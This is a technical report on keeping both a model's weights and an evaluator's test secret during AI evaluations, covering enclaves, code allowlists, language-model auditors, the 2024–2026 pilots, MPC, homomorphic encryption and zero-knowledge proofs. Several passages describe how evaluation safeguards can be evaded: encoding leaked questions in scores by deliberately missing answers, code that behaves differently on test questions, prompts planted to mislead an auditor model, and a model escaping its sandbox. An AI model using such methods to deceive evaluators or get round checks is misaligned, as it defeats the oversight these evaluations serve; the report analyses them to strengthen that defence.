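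A mock asset has the same interface as the real one but invented contents. The developer could give the institute a fake model that accepts prompts and returns filler text, and the institute could give the developer a file of made-up questions. Each side can then write and debug its code without seeing the other's secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes using mocks this way in the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. However, a mock test reveals the format of the real one, which could help a developer tune its model. If the model only takes and returns text, it is probably safer for the two sides to agree on a standard interface and do without mocks.

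One party rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Both parties check the attestation, then upload their secrets and their code, with any sensitive parts of the code redacted. Each reviews the other's redacted code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and it sends the result only to the recipients the parties chose beforehand. In the 2024 trial, the researcher also had to submit explicit policies on how the code could use the secret assets, and a shared log recorded every action.

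A reviewer has little reason to approve a redacted passage without some assurance about what it does. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that programs are built from functions, which are built from smaller functions, and at some level these contain no secrets. A developer may have found a valuable new way to combine matrix multiplications, but matrix multiplication itself is a standard function in public libraries such as PyTorch. The developer can therefore hide the combination as long as the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed allowlist. A program called syft-restrict checks this, and the enclave attests to the result. If no function on the list can open a network connection or write data where it might leave the enclave, the hidden code can't send the questions out directly.

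In an invented example, the institute might see this:

```
def answer(prompt):
    tokens = encode(prompt)
    # [340 lines hidden; they call only matmul, add, softmax, reshape]
    return decode(tokens)
```

The evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

### What can still get past an allowlist

A working allowlist blocks direct routes out of the enclave, such as network connections and files. It also catches mistakes, such as a leftover line of code that logs every prompt, and these may well be more common than deliberate theft.

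An allowlist is hard to enforce in Python, the language PySyft users write in, because a program can often reach a forbidden function indirectly, through objects it is allowed to handle. Python once included modules for restricting untrusted code, but its developers disabled them in version 2.3 because of security holes they couldn't readily fix, according to Python's *Restricted Execution* documentation. An evaluation needs a much narrower range of functions, so its checker can be stricter, for example by rejecting anything except plain arithmetic. The checker would still need testing by people trying to break it.

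Another approach is to check the compiled program. In *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020), the owner of a secret program compiles it with a tool that inserts safety checks, for example before each instruction that could write data outside the enclave. A small public verifier inside the enclave then runs the program only if every check is in place. The other party can read the verifier's roughly 2,000 lines of code without seeing the secret program. The checks slowed programs by about 20% on average. The prototype ran on Intel's SGX, with about 96 megabytes of usable memory, so it could not run a large model on a GPU.

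Neither method stops hidden code from smuggling information through the permitted output. The developer's hidden code reads every question and controls every answer. Suppose the developer receives only the number of correct answers out of 1,000. This has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most

log2(1001) ≈ 10 bits,

or about two letters of text. If the hidden code can tell which of its answers are right, it can pass on four bits quite cheaply. By deliberately missing up to 15 questions, it can choose the remainder when the number of correct answers is divided by 16. This lowers the score by at most 1.5 points.

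Ten bits is a small leak, but a full set of answers could contain the entire test. If each of the 1,000 questions is 200 characters long, they take up about 200 kilobytes, and hidden code in the developer's software could copy them into the answers. The developer should therefore receive no more than the score. The evaluator already knows the questions, so it can usually receive the answers too. Hidden code in the evaluator's software could copy weights into the report, but a one-megabyte report could hold less than a hundred-thousandth of a 140-gigabyte model. It could easily hold a description of the architecture, though, so the developer would still want a limit on the report's size.

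Liu and colleagues build such limits into the enclave. In one of their examples, a drug company runs a secret program on a hospital's patient records. The enclave lets the program send only one fixed-length message, which can be as short as one bit indicating whether the hospital has suitable patients for a trial.

Hidden code can also send signals through its behaviour if its owner operates the machine or works with the operator. The operator can't read the enclave's memory, but can see how long the code runs, how much data it sends and what requests it makes to the operating system. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a sandbox designed to block most of these signals. The sandbox makes the size of the output depend only on the size of the input, handles most operating system requests itself, and lets the program process each input only once. The program can still send a signal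 through its running time, but only once per request. Duddu and He deal with part of the timing problem by making the model generate the same number of tokens for every request and discarding the padding. Every answer then takes as long as the longest one, which is probably acceptable in a test.

An allowlist also can't show that the hidden code works as its owner claims. Inference code that uses only permitted arithmetic could detect a question about explosives and refuse to answer it, even though the commercial version would help. Butler Lampson observed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) that a customer who gets wrong results from a computing service has those results as evidence, while a leak of the customer's data generally leaves no sign. Under two-sided secrecy, even wrong results are weak evidence, because the evaluator can't read the code that produced the answers and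 the developer can't see the questions behind the score.

In practice, the two sides may get less assurance than this. The 2026 Gemini evaluation, for example, included code that they could not fully inspect or allowlist.

### A language model as the sealed auditor

Ideally, someone would read the hidden code, report whether it was acceptable, and then forget it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving jobs like this to a language model in a sealed environment such as an enclave. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, the inputs it will accept and the outputs it may give. For the millionaires' problem, the inputs are two whole numbers, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

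A language model can answer questions that nobody knows how to write as a formula, though it is an inefficient way to compare two numbers. In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data unsafely. The model examines the company's code and database, and the regulator sees only its answer, YES or NO. They also suggest that a public model could examine the private parts of an enclave's software during attestation, which they say would provide a "soft guarantee". In an evaluation, such a model could read the developer's hidden inference code and report whether the code treats test questions differently from customers' questions.

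If a simple filter blocks everything except YES and NO, the answer reveals at most one bit, however badly the model behaves, so secrecy doesn't have to depend on the model. The parties still have to rely on the model for a correct answer. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this is a weaker guarantee than cryptography provides, partly because ordinary language is imprecise. For example, the developer and the evaluator might disagree about what "treats differently" means.

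They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with a definite answer. They gave it 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 25 points, each point marked with one of three colours, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how well a sealed auditor would work today. The researchers also noticed that models succeeded more often when they wrote a program to check the colouring. A sealed auditor might therefore do better by writing a program for the enclave to run, at least for questions precise enough for a program to settle.

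Deliberate deception may remain a problem even with more capable models. The developer writes the code that the auditor reads, and could add misleading comments or instructions to steer the auditor towards the wrong answer. Both sides need access to the auditor model to verify what the enclave is running, so the developer can test attacks on its own copy until one works. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that using open models makes such attacks easier to prepare.

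If the auditor is allowed to write more than one word, it also has to be trusted not to reveal secrets. Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one task, the model had to answer other parties' questions about a private document without revealing certain protected words. The undefended models revealed some of those words in 57% to 100% of cases when asked questions designed to extract them. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such attacks and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This cut the rate to about 1%, or up to 3% if paraphrases count as leaks.

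Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, but whether it is depends on how many questions an attacker can ask. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The count of paraphrased leaks may also be too low, because the researchers used the same model, Qwen3-8B, both to check the answers and to judge whether they had leaked. It might miss the same paraphrases in both roles. The defences were also slow. The models took 2 to 3 seconds to answer, the check took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting an answer took 29.4 seconds.

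Limiting the auditor to YES or NO avoids most of these leaks but makes mistakes hard to correct. A developer whose code fails the inspection would want to know which lines caused the failure. The enclave could send that information only to the developer, who already knows the code. But if the developer then said the auditor had misread those lines, the evaluator could not check without seeing them.

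## The pilots from 2024 to 2026

Three projects have tried out enclaves for joint evaluations of language models since 2024. Only the Gemini evaluations of 2026 involved real secrets on both sides, and they have the fewest published numbers. The other two used public models, but they measured how long two organisations take to agree on a test and how much an enclave slows the test down.

### GPT-2 and five biology questions

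In 2024, OpenMined tested its approval process with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

Anthropic and the institute each ran a server that held its stand-in and a mock version of that stand-in. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. GPU enclaves were still in public beta at the time. The parties had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection before the three systems could communicate. Online services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestations. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, but both sides would have to trust whoever did.

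With everyone on a call, the group took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run one small program. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the other 27 minutes or so reaching agreement. The researchers attributed the 71 seconds mainly to immature software and considered the human time the more important finding.

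The researcher who proposed the test could see the model's whole architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a developer with a proprietary model would object. OpenMined planned to fix this problem with deferred execution, in which a researcher writes instructions without access to the real model and the enclave carries them out later. The trial covered running the model but not the grading.

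Trask and colleagues had planned to assess how far each side trusted the system, how easy it was to use, and how long each organisation took to approve its own participation. They published a measurement only for ease of use, based on the timed call. The trial therefore can't show how long the legal and managerial approvals took, which was probably much longer than the call.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

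The first evaluation with real secrets took place in July and August 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MLCommons supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, and AVERI ran the test with OpenMined's PySyft software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

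Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its standing. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to June 2025, and Google had marketed the model as the fastest and cheapest in its family. Google has released newer models in the same line, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* compares two of them. An older, cheaper model was a sensible choice for a pilot, because a leak would have harmed Google less. But that choice is weak evidence that a developer would put its best model through the same process.

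The whole model ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel processor with TDX protection in Google Cloud. Google streamed the weights into the enclave uncompressed. Google has not published the model's size, but the hardware suggests a rough upper limit. At two bytes per weight, 80 gigabytes can hold 40 billion weights, so the model probably has fewer than that, unless the software kept some weights in the machine's main memory.

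Google normally builds its models around its own chips, called TPUs, and the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* confirms that Google trained this model on them. But TPUs did not yet support confidential computing in late 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. This may be why the pilot used an Nvidia chip.

AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded. AILuminate normally uses AI graders and gives each system one of five grades, starting at Poor, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. AVERI's findings are therefore not comparable with a published AILuminate grade. MLCommons keeps its grader secret too, so human grading avoided the need to protect a third party's secret.

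AVERI's representatives had also sat earlier on the MLCommons working groups that defined the benchmark's hazards and the rules for judging violations, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely within those groups. Trask and colleagues call the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so it isn't clear which version the prompts came from.

No score for Gemini is public. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale quantitative ones. The joint technical report gives no prompt count, running time or cost for either evaluation, and doesn't identify who graded the answers in the Singapore one. Readers can't tell whether the model did well, or whether the test was large enough to show it. The pilots do show that several organisations could complete the whole process with real secrets, which nobody had publicly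 done before with a proprietary language model.

Most of what outsiders know about the pilots comes from the participants. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. MINT Research quotes AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, as saying that AVERI took no payment for the evaluation. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

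### What AVERI had to take on trust

Restricting all of Google's hidden code to an allowlist would have required rebuilding the model from layers available in open-source libraries, which the team judged too much engineering for a pilot. Some proprietary functions therefore stayed in the program, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to the allowlist. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

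The lack of a complete allowlist is the most serious gap that Trask and colleagues admit, because the model's code has to read every prompt unencrypted. Google's model server communicated with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. But a program that uses such a socket can still try to open a network connection, and without a complete allowlist, secrecy depended on the rest of the enclave's software blocking that connection.

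AVERI also relied on Google to check the attestation and to supply an operating system that outsiders can't rebuild exactly. Google was the developer, the host and the verifier. A later section covers how much trust that requires.

Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That may well be true, but AVERI could not confirm it. The set-up probably gave good protection against accidents. For example, if a forgotten line of code had written the prompts to a log inside the enclave, the log would have become unreadable when the enclave shut down. AVERI had much less assurance that Google could not copy the prompts deliberately, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google tried.

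Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test advanced models for hacking skills. They write that if a model tried to change its own weights or escape its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. This seems wrong for the measurements they describe, which the enclave takes as each layer of software loads. Elsewhere in the report, they warn that an administrator who can log in could change the code after the enclave has signed its hash. A model that gained similar control could presumably do the same. Catching it would require checks that continue while the model runs.

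### Looking inside a model

AVERI and the Singapore institute sent prompts and read answers, as they could have done over an API. Some evaluators also want to examine a model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* gives the example of hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model without fully succeeding. Tests that look only at answers can't reliably detect what remains.

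Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave system for this kind of work. Its researcher Alejandro Tlaie had already argued in 2025, with Farrell, that outside evaluators should see more than a model's answers. The system lets an evaluator make limited requests about what happens inside the model without receiving the weights. The evaluator can copy activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, or change them to see how the answer changes. It can also see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle a given word. Software restricts and monitors the data that leaves the enclave.

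In 2026, Pour Demain tested the idea on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It ran the model with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations. Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, provided the platform, and two of its staff, McCann-Sayles and Verma, published the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the findings, though it published an unflattering number.

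This trial had no secret weights to protect, because the GLM-5 family is public and outsiders run it themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*, for example, lists speeds and prices for GLM-5, which is closely related to the trial's model, on the same kind of chip. The choice of hardware would have mattered more with a secret model, because Nvidia's H200 systems leave the links between GPUs unencrypted.

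McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38%. They attribute the whole range to GLM-5.1, but their table gives 33.4% for that model and 38.3% for what appears to be a second, unnamed one. The running times below seem to be for the second model.

| How the model ran | Time outside the enclave | Time inside | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
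| One instruction at a time, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| One instruction at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The difference between the first two rows comes from how the main processor controls the GPU. The GPU carries out hundreds of operations to generate one token, and the processor can start each with a separate instruction. That is wasteful, so vLLM, the program that runs the model, normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. Nvidia calls this feature CUDA Graphs.

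vllm-lens works by attaching small pieces of Python code to the model's layers. A replayed recording runs entirely on the GPU and skips this code, so the tool has to turn recording off and make vLLM send every instruction separately, which is called eager mode.

Inside an enclave, each of those instructions also incurs the delay described earlier, about 12 microseconds on newer B200 chips. If a token takes 500 instructions, the delay adds up to

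500 × 12 microseconds = 6 milliseconds per token,

compared with 12 microseconds for one replayed instruction. These are illustrative numbers for a different chip, but they show why a delay that hardly matters in normal use becomes significant in eager mode.

In the second row of the table, the model ran in eager mode without vllm-lens and still slowed by 33.1% inside the enclave, so the tool's own code added about five percentage points at most. Outside the enclave, eager mode took 1.589 seconds, about 3.6 times as long as a normal run. Most of the delay for an evaluator who uses vllm-lens therefore comes from eager mode, and the enclave adds about a third to that running time.

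McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers that the evaluator wants to observe in eager mode and replaying the rest from a recording. Nobody had tried this when they wrote. It should help most when the evaluator needs activations from only a few layers, and very little when it needs them from every layer.

### How much slower an ordinary test runs

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown in the Gemini pilots at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post about the H100 and didn't publish a measurement of their own. The account of the 2024 trial also quotes a figure below 5%.

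Other measurements are less encouraging, particularly for newer chips. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, slowed by less than 7% in typical use and almost not at all for large models or long texts. Phala, another confidential computing company, measured larger slowdowns on the newer B300.

| Measured by | Hardware | Slowdown |
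|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as quoted by Trask and colleagues | H100 | Under 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper generation | Under 7% in typical use |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200s, GLM-5.1 running normally | 6.7% |
| Phala | B300 | 13% to 22% for standard models, up to 25% for models made of sub-networks |

Phala's explanation is that each generation of GPUs computes faster while the encrypted path to the GPU hardly improves, so the path takes up a growing share of the total time. NVIDIA acknowledges that the encrypted path slows small units of work more than large ones. Evaluators can often avoid this by processing many prompts at once, since nobody is waiting for an individual answer.

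Independent evidence is scarce. When Tinfoil (2026) looked for public measurements of Nvidia's confidential mode, it found few that covered more than a single Hopper GPU and no figures for the Blackwell generation. Most of the companies that have since published such measurements sell the technology.

### The agreement between NIST and OpenMined

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. They expect the work to inform voluntary standards and recommended practices.

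The announcement names no developer, model or date for a trial. Its examples differ from those in the Gemini pilots. One is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, for which an evaluator might need an employer's private records. The hidden data would then belong to a company that uses AI, and keeping it secret would protect that company's staff and customers as well as the test.

MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that Trask and colleagues mention, is a precedent from medicine. It lets hospitals test medical AI on patient data without the data leaving the premises. It has also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service used for the Gemini pilots.

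### Whether people are now the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues think the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code has replaced hardware overhead as the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation. They cite the 2024 trial as support but give no figures for the time people spent on the Gemini pilots. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their part in the work.

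The 2024 timing is weak support on its own. Human activity took up 96% of the call largely because the test had only five rows. Running AILuminate's official set of 12,000 prompts at one second each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, far longer than the call. The call also involved no real secrets, so nobody had much reason to read the code suspiciously.

A comparison of costs supports the researchers better. SemiAnalysis puts the price of running GLM-5 on H200s at about $0.59 per million tokens. If each of 12,000 prompts uses 1,000 tokens, the test costs

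12,000 × 1,000 × $0.59 / 1,000,000 ≈ $7.

A 25% slowdown would add less than $2. Even if eager mode and the enclave together made the test five times as expensive, it would cost about $35, much less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

For the largest models, though, engineering still looks like a bottleneck. Even though Google's model fitted on one GPU, the team couldn't remove all of the proprietary code from it. Larger models will also need clusters of protected machines.

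These evaluations should take less staff time with practice. Two organisations can reuse a contract, and an evaluator that has already reviewed a program needs to review only the changes. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt common names for levels of access, which would leave less to negotiate each time. The time saved would matter more if outside audits became routine. MINT Research notes that Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, although those audits concern compliance and may not need hidden tests.

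A designer whose research fed into the 2024 trial came to a similar view. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* treats getting institutions to work together as the main challenge, and a harder one than keeping the computation confidential.

People on the 2024 call found that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Trask and colleagues adopted this as a long-term goal. Such an icon would suit the attestation checks, which software can carry out automatically. But a browser's padlock shows only that the connection is private, and a dishonest website can have one too. An evaluator would still need someone to read the developer's code and decide whether it was safe to give that code access to the questions.

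## Using cryptography instead of trusted hardware

An enclave keeps both secrets only if its chip works as the manufacturer promises. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the developer and the evaluator instead use their own ordinary computers and exchange messages that look random. At the end they learn the score, but neither learns the other's input. MPC takes far more computing and network traffic than an enclave.

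### Splitting a weight and an input into shares

MPC often uses secret sharing, in which each party holds one of two random-looking numbers that add up to the secret. Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 7, and a test has a single input, x = 12. After every calculation, both parties keep only the last two digits. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers.

The developer picks a random number, 61, and sends the evaluator 46, because 61 + 46 = 107, which ends in 07. The evaluator keeps 27 and sends the developer 85, because 27 + 85 = 112. To add w and x, each party adds the two numbers it holds:

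| | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 61 | 46 | 7 |
| x | 85 | 27 | 12 |
| w + x | 46 | 73 | 19 |

The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from the 46, since every weight from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce it. Addition also needs no further messages.

Multiplication does. If each party multiplies its own two shares, they get 85 and 42, which add up to 27 instead of 84. The full product is

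(61 + 46) × (85 + 27) = 61 × 85 + 61 × 27 + 46 × 85 + 46 × 27,

and each of the two middle terms needs one number from each party.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Nobody taking part knows these numbers, but each party gets a share of all three in advance. Say a = 33, b = 58 and c = 14, the last two digits of 1,914. The parties exchange messages to reveal d = w − a = 74 and e = x − b = 54. These are safe to reveal because a and b are random. Then

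w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e,

which gives 14 + 92 + 82 + 96 = 284, or 84. Both parties know d and e, so each can calculate its share of this sum alone. The triple can't be used again. As Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) explain in *FuseFSS*, hiding two values with the same random number would reveal the difference between them.

Somebody has to create the triples. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used system in which a trusted dealer creates them. The dealer never sees the weights or the questions, but if it told the evaluator the value of a, the evaluator could add d and get the weight. The two parties can create the triples themselves with another protocol, though this presumably takes more computation or communication. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) calls the absence of collusion the fundamental assumption of MPC. Here the threat is collusion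 between a dealer and one of the two parties, because the developer and the evaluator could only give away their own secrets by colluding with each other.

### Why non-linear steps are expensive

Language models also use functions that can't be built exactly from addition and multiplication. A simple one is max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the two-digit system, 50 to 99 can stand for −50 to −1, so −5 is stored as 95. Its shares might be 38 and 57. The holder of 38 can't tell whether the hidden number is negative, because a second share of 64 would have made it 2. The parties have to find the sign without putting the number back together, which takes several rounds of messages or large keys prepared in advance.

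Modern models use more complicated functions, such as softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Sigma calculates each exponential from two tables of 256 entries, which the parties consult without learning which entries they used. To process 128 tokens with Llama2-7B, Sigma has to compute 131,072 softmaxes and apply another non-linear function about 45 million times.

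*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and describes non-linear steps as using the most resources, whereas matrix multiplication uses the most in ordinary use. Better protocols have narrowed the gap. In Sigma's measurements for Llama2-7B, the activation functions, softmax and normalisation took about 5 of the 23 seconds. Much of the rest went on matrix multiplications and the rounding after them, and rounding is also a non-linear step.

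Many systems save time by approximating these functions, which could change the score. The change was small with Sigma, where Llama2-7B got 69.92% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word, compared with 70.17% in ordinary software. Of the 62 systems, only 7 run the model exactly, while 40 approximate it and 14 modify it. An evaluator using one of those 14 would be testing a different model from the one customers use.

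### Parties who cheat

Most MPC systems assume both parties are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. A "malicious" party may also break the protocol. For example, if the parties hold shares of the number of correct answers, a malicious developer could add 50 to its share before revealing it, which would raise the score by 50 without the evaluator noticing.

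Das and colleagues classify 55 of the 62 systems as semi-honest and only 4 as secure against malicious parties. This is a serious weakness for evaluations, since developers benefit from high scores and each side controls its own computer. One defence is to attach an authentication code to every share, so that a changed share fails a check. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) reports that protocols that withstand a cheating majority, the kind needed with only two parties, are about ten times less efficient than those with weaker protection.

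Adding a third party can help. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that withstands cheating. They report that, excluding preparation, its speed is comparable to that of semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2, both small models. But the developer and evaluator would have to agree on a third organisation, as they would for escrow.

Both sides usually have to know the model's architecture, because they carry out the same sequence of operations. The number of tokens in each question is often visible too.

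### What TRUCE measured in 2024

Rajore and colleagues compared a trusted third party, an enclave and MPC on the same tests. Each machine had an H100 GPU. The MPC runs used Sigma on two machines connected at 24 gigabits per second. The times below are in seconds per item.

| Model and test | Items | Third party | Enclave | MPC | MPC traffic for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 (text) | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1,442 GB |
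| Airavata on IndicXNLI (text) | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA (text) | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 on ImageNet-1k (images) | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3,167 GB |

The Llama2-7B test takes about four and a half minutes with a third party. It would take about three seconds (1%) longer in an enclave. With MPC it would take 17.6 hours, or about 230 times as long as with a third party. These totals assume that every item takes as long as the average of the ten samples Rajore and colleagues timed.

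Running Llama2-7B under MPC generates 38.6 GB of network traffic per item. Even if half of it travelled in each direction at once, sending it over the connection would take about 6.4 seconds, more than half of the measured time. Two organisations connected over the ordinary internet would probably wait much longer.

The figures also seem to leave out the dealer's keys. Das and colleagues put these at 255 GB per query for a model of this size, compared with the 38.6 GB that Rajore and colleagues counted. Every query needs new keys, so the full test would need about 1.3 million GB of them. Sending them over the same 24-gigabit connection would take about five days, though the dealer could do it before the test.

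Rajore and colleagues call the computing overhead of MPC "tractable". That is fair for BERT-Base and VGG16, which would finish in under an hour, and for a single run of Llama2-7B on short questions. It is less convincing for tests with long answers, because the model has to run once for each token it generates.

### Where the cost of MPC stands in 2026

The largest model run with cryptography in published research had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when Gupta and colleagues ran Llama2-13B. Das and colleagues found no conventional system that had run a larger one by July 2026. The larger exceptions either protect less of the model or do less computation per token. One encrypts only part of a 70-billion-weight model, and another uses about 2.8 billion of its 16.4 billion weights for each token. Most researchers still test much smaller models, about the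 size of BERT, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

Speeds have improved only modestly. Ma and colleagues made Sigma's approach 1.24 to 1.50 times faster and its keys 20% to 24% smaller, but they still rely on a dealer and assume semi-honest parties. Their default setting also treats the weights as public, though they say their method works with secret-shared weights too.

Das and colleagues used published measurements to project how long larger models would take. The first row below is the time for one pass over a 128-token prompt, and the other rows are times per token.

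| System | 7–13 billion weights, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma: two parties and a dealer, without preparation | 23–38 s | 115 s | 6.4 min |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee: two parties, MPC with homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at once | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |

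An unprotected 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token. The projections seem reasonable as order-of-magnitude estimates. Das and colleagues used Sigma's times on smaller models to predict its time at 13 billion weights, and were within 7.7%. But a 405-billion-weight model is 31 times the size of any model measured. The rows are also a poor basis for ranking the systems, because their hardware and security assumptions differ. Of the 1,891 pairs of systems in the review, only one was directly comparable.

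At PUMA's published speed, writing 100-token answers to the institute's 1,000 questions would take about 190 days on one set of machines. At the projected speed for a model with 70 billion weights, it would take about five years. Splitting the questions among more machines would shorten the time, but the cost would grow with the number of machines.

Slow inference is less of a problem for an evaluation than for a chatbot, because nobody is waiting for an answer and the evaluator can submit many questions together. NEXUS takes about 28 minutes per token for a single query, but an average of 52 seconds per token for each query in a batch of 32. At the batched rate, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 14 hours.

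### Computing on encrypted questions

Fully homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, whose model turns them into encrypted answers. Only the evaluator can decrypt the answers, so it can grade them on its own computers and never has to share its labels. Unlike MPC, this method doesn't require the two sides to exchange messages throughout the calculation.

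The most common scheme for language models, CKKS, supports approximate addition and multiplication, so developers have to replace softmax and similar functions with approximations built from those two operations. Each encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before it needs a slow refresh called bootstrapping.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama-3-8B on 128 private tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the prompt. On eight H100s, reading 1,000 such questions would take about seven hours, before the model wrote any long answers. The software is becoming easier to obtain. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source implementation that runs on a single H100.

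Encryption doesn't stop the developer from running a different model. The evaluator would receive properly encrypted answers either way.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs deal with that kind of dishonesty. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving facts about training, explains that such a proof can convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the model.

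*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to evaluation scores. The developer first converts the model into a list of arithmetic conditions that a correct run must satisfy. It then runs the test normally and makes a proof for each output. Each proof shows that a model with secret weights W produced output y from input x, and includes a hash of W. If the developer later gives a customer an answer with a proof that includes the same hash, the customer knows that the answer came from the tested model.

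In this system, the questions are public. South and colleagues suggest that a developer could hide them from the public by publishing only a hash of the test. The developer would still have the questions, because it needs both them and the weights to run the model and make the proof. A zero-knowledge proof limits only what the person checking it learns, so it can't hide the test from the developer who makes it.

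Such a proof could still protect one test from contamination. The developer would publish the hash of its weights before the evaluator revealed the questions, then prove the score those weights achieved. This order would prevent the developer from training that model on the questions, but it could still use them to train its next model, so the evaluator would need a new test each time. In principle, the two sides could keep the questions secret by making the proof jointly with MPC, but this would combine two techniques that each require a great deal of computation.

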